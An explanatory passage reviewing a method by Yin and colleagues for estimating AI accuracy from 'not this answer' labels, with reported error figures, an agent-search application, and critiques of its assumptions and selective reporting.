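Yin and colleagues generated the labels in their experiments from known answers, without specialists. On MMLU-Pro, adding "not this answer" labels to 300 ordinary ones reduced the estimated standard error from 2.4 to 1.8 points. On a set of company reports from 16 industries, it fell only from 7.1 to 6.5. Some improvement was certain because the combined estimate used more labels. Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The agents it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They tried guiding the search with both *q* and the corrected accuracy and reported whichever worked better, which may make the result look better than it is.

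The method depends on choosing specialists uniformly at random, but a hospital would normally send a case to the most likely department. If that routing led specialists to rule out half of the AI system's wrong answers instead of a third, *q* would be 85%, and an accuracy of 70% would appear to be 55%. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 2% of the ruled-out answers were actually correct, the estimate would be 3.6 percentage points too low.

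If only one AI system needs testing, asking the specialist whose field contains the system's answer is simpler. The specialist's yes or no shows directly whether the system is right, so 100 questions give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 6.9. But labels from random assignment don't depend on the system's answers, so an evaluator can reuse them for other systems. The evaluator could also use them to measure the accuracy of graders that choose an answer themselves, which would help set those graders' log-odds weights.
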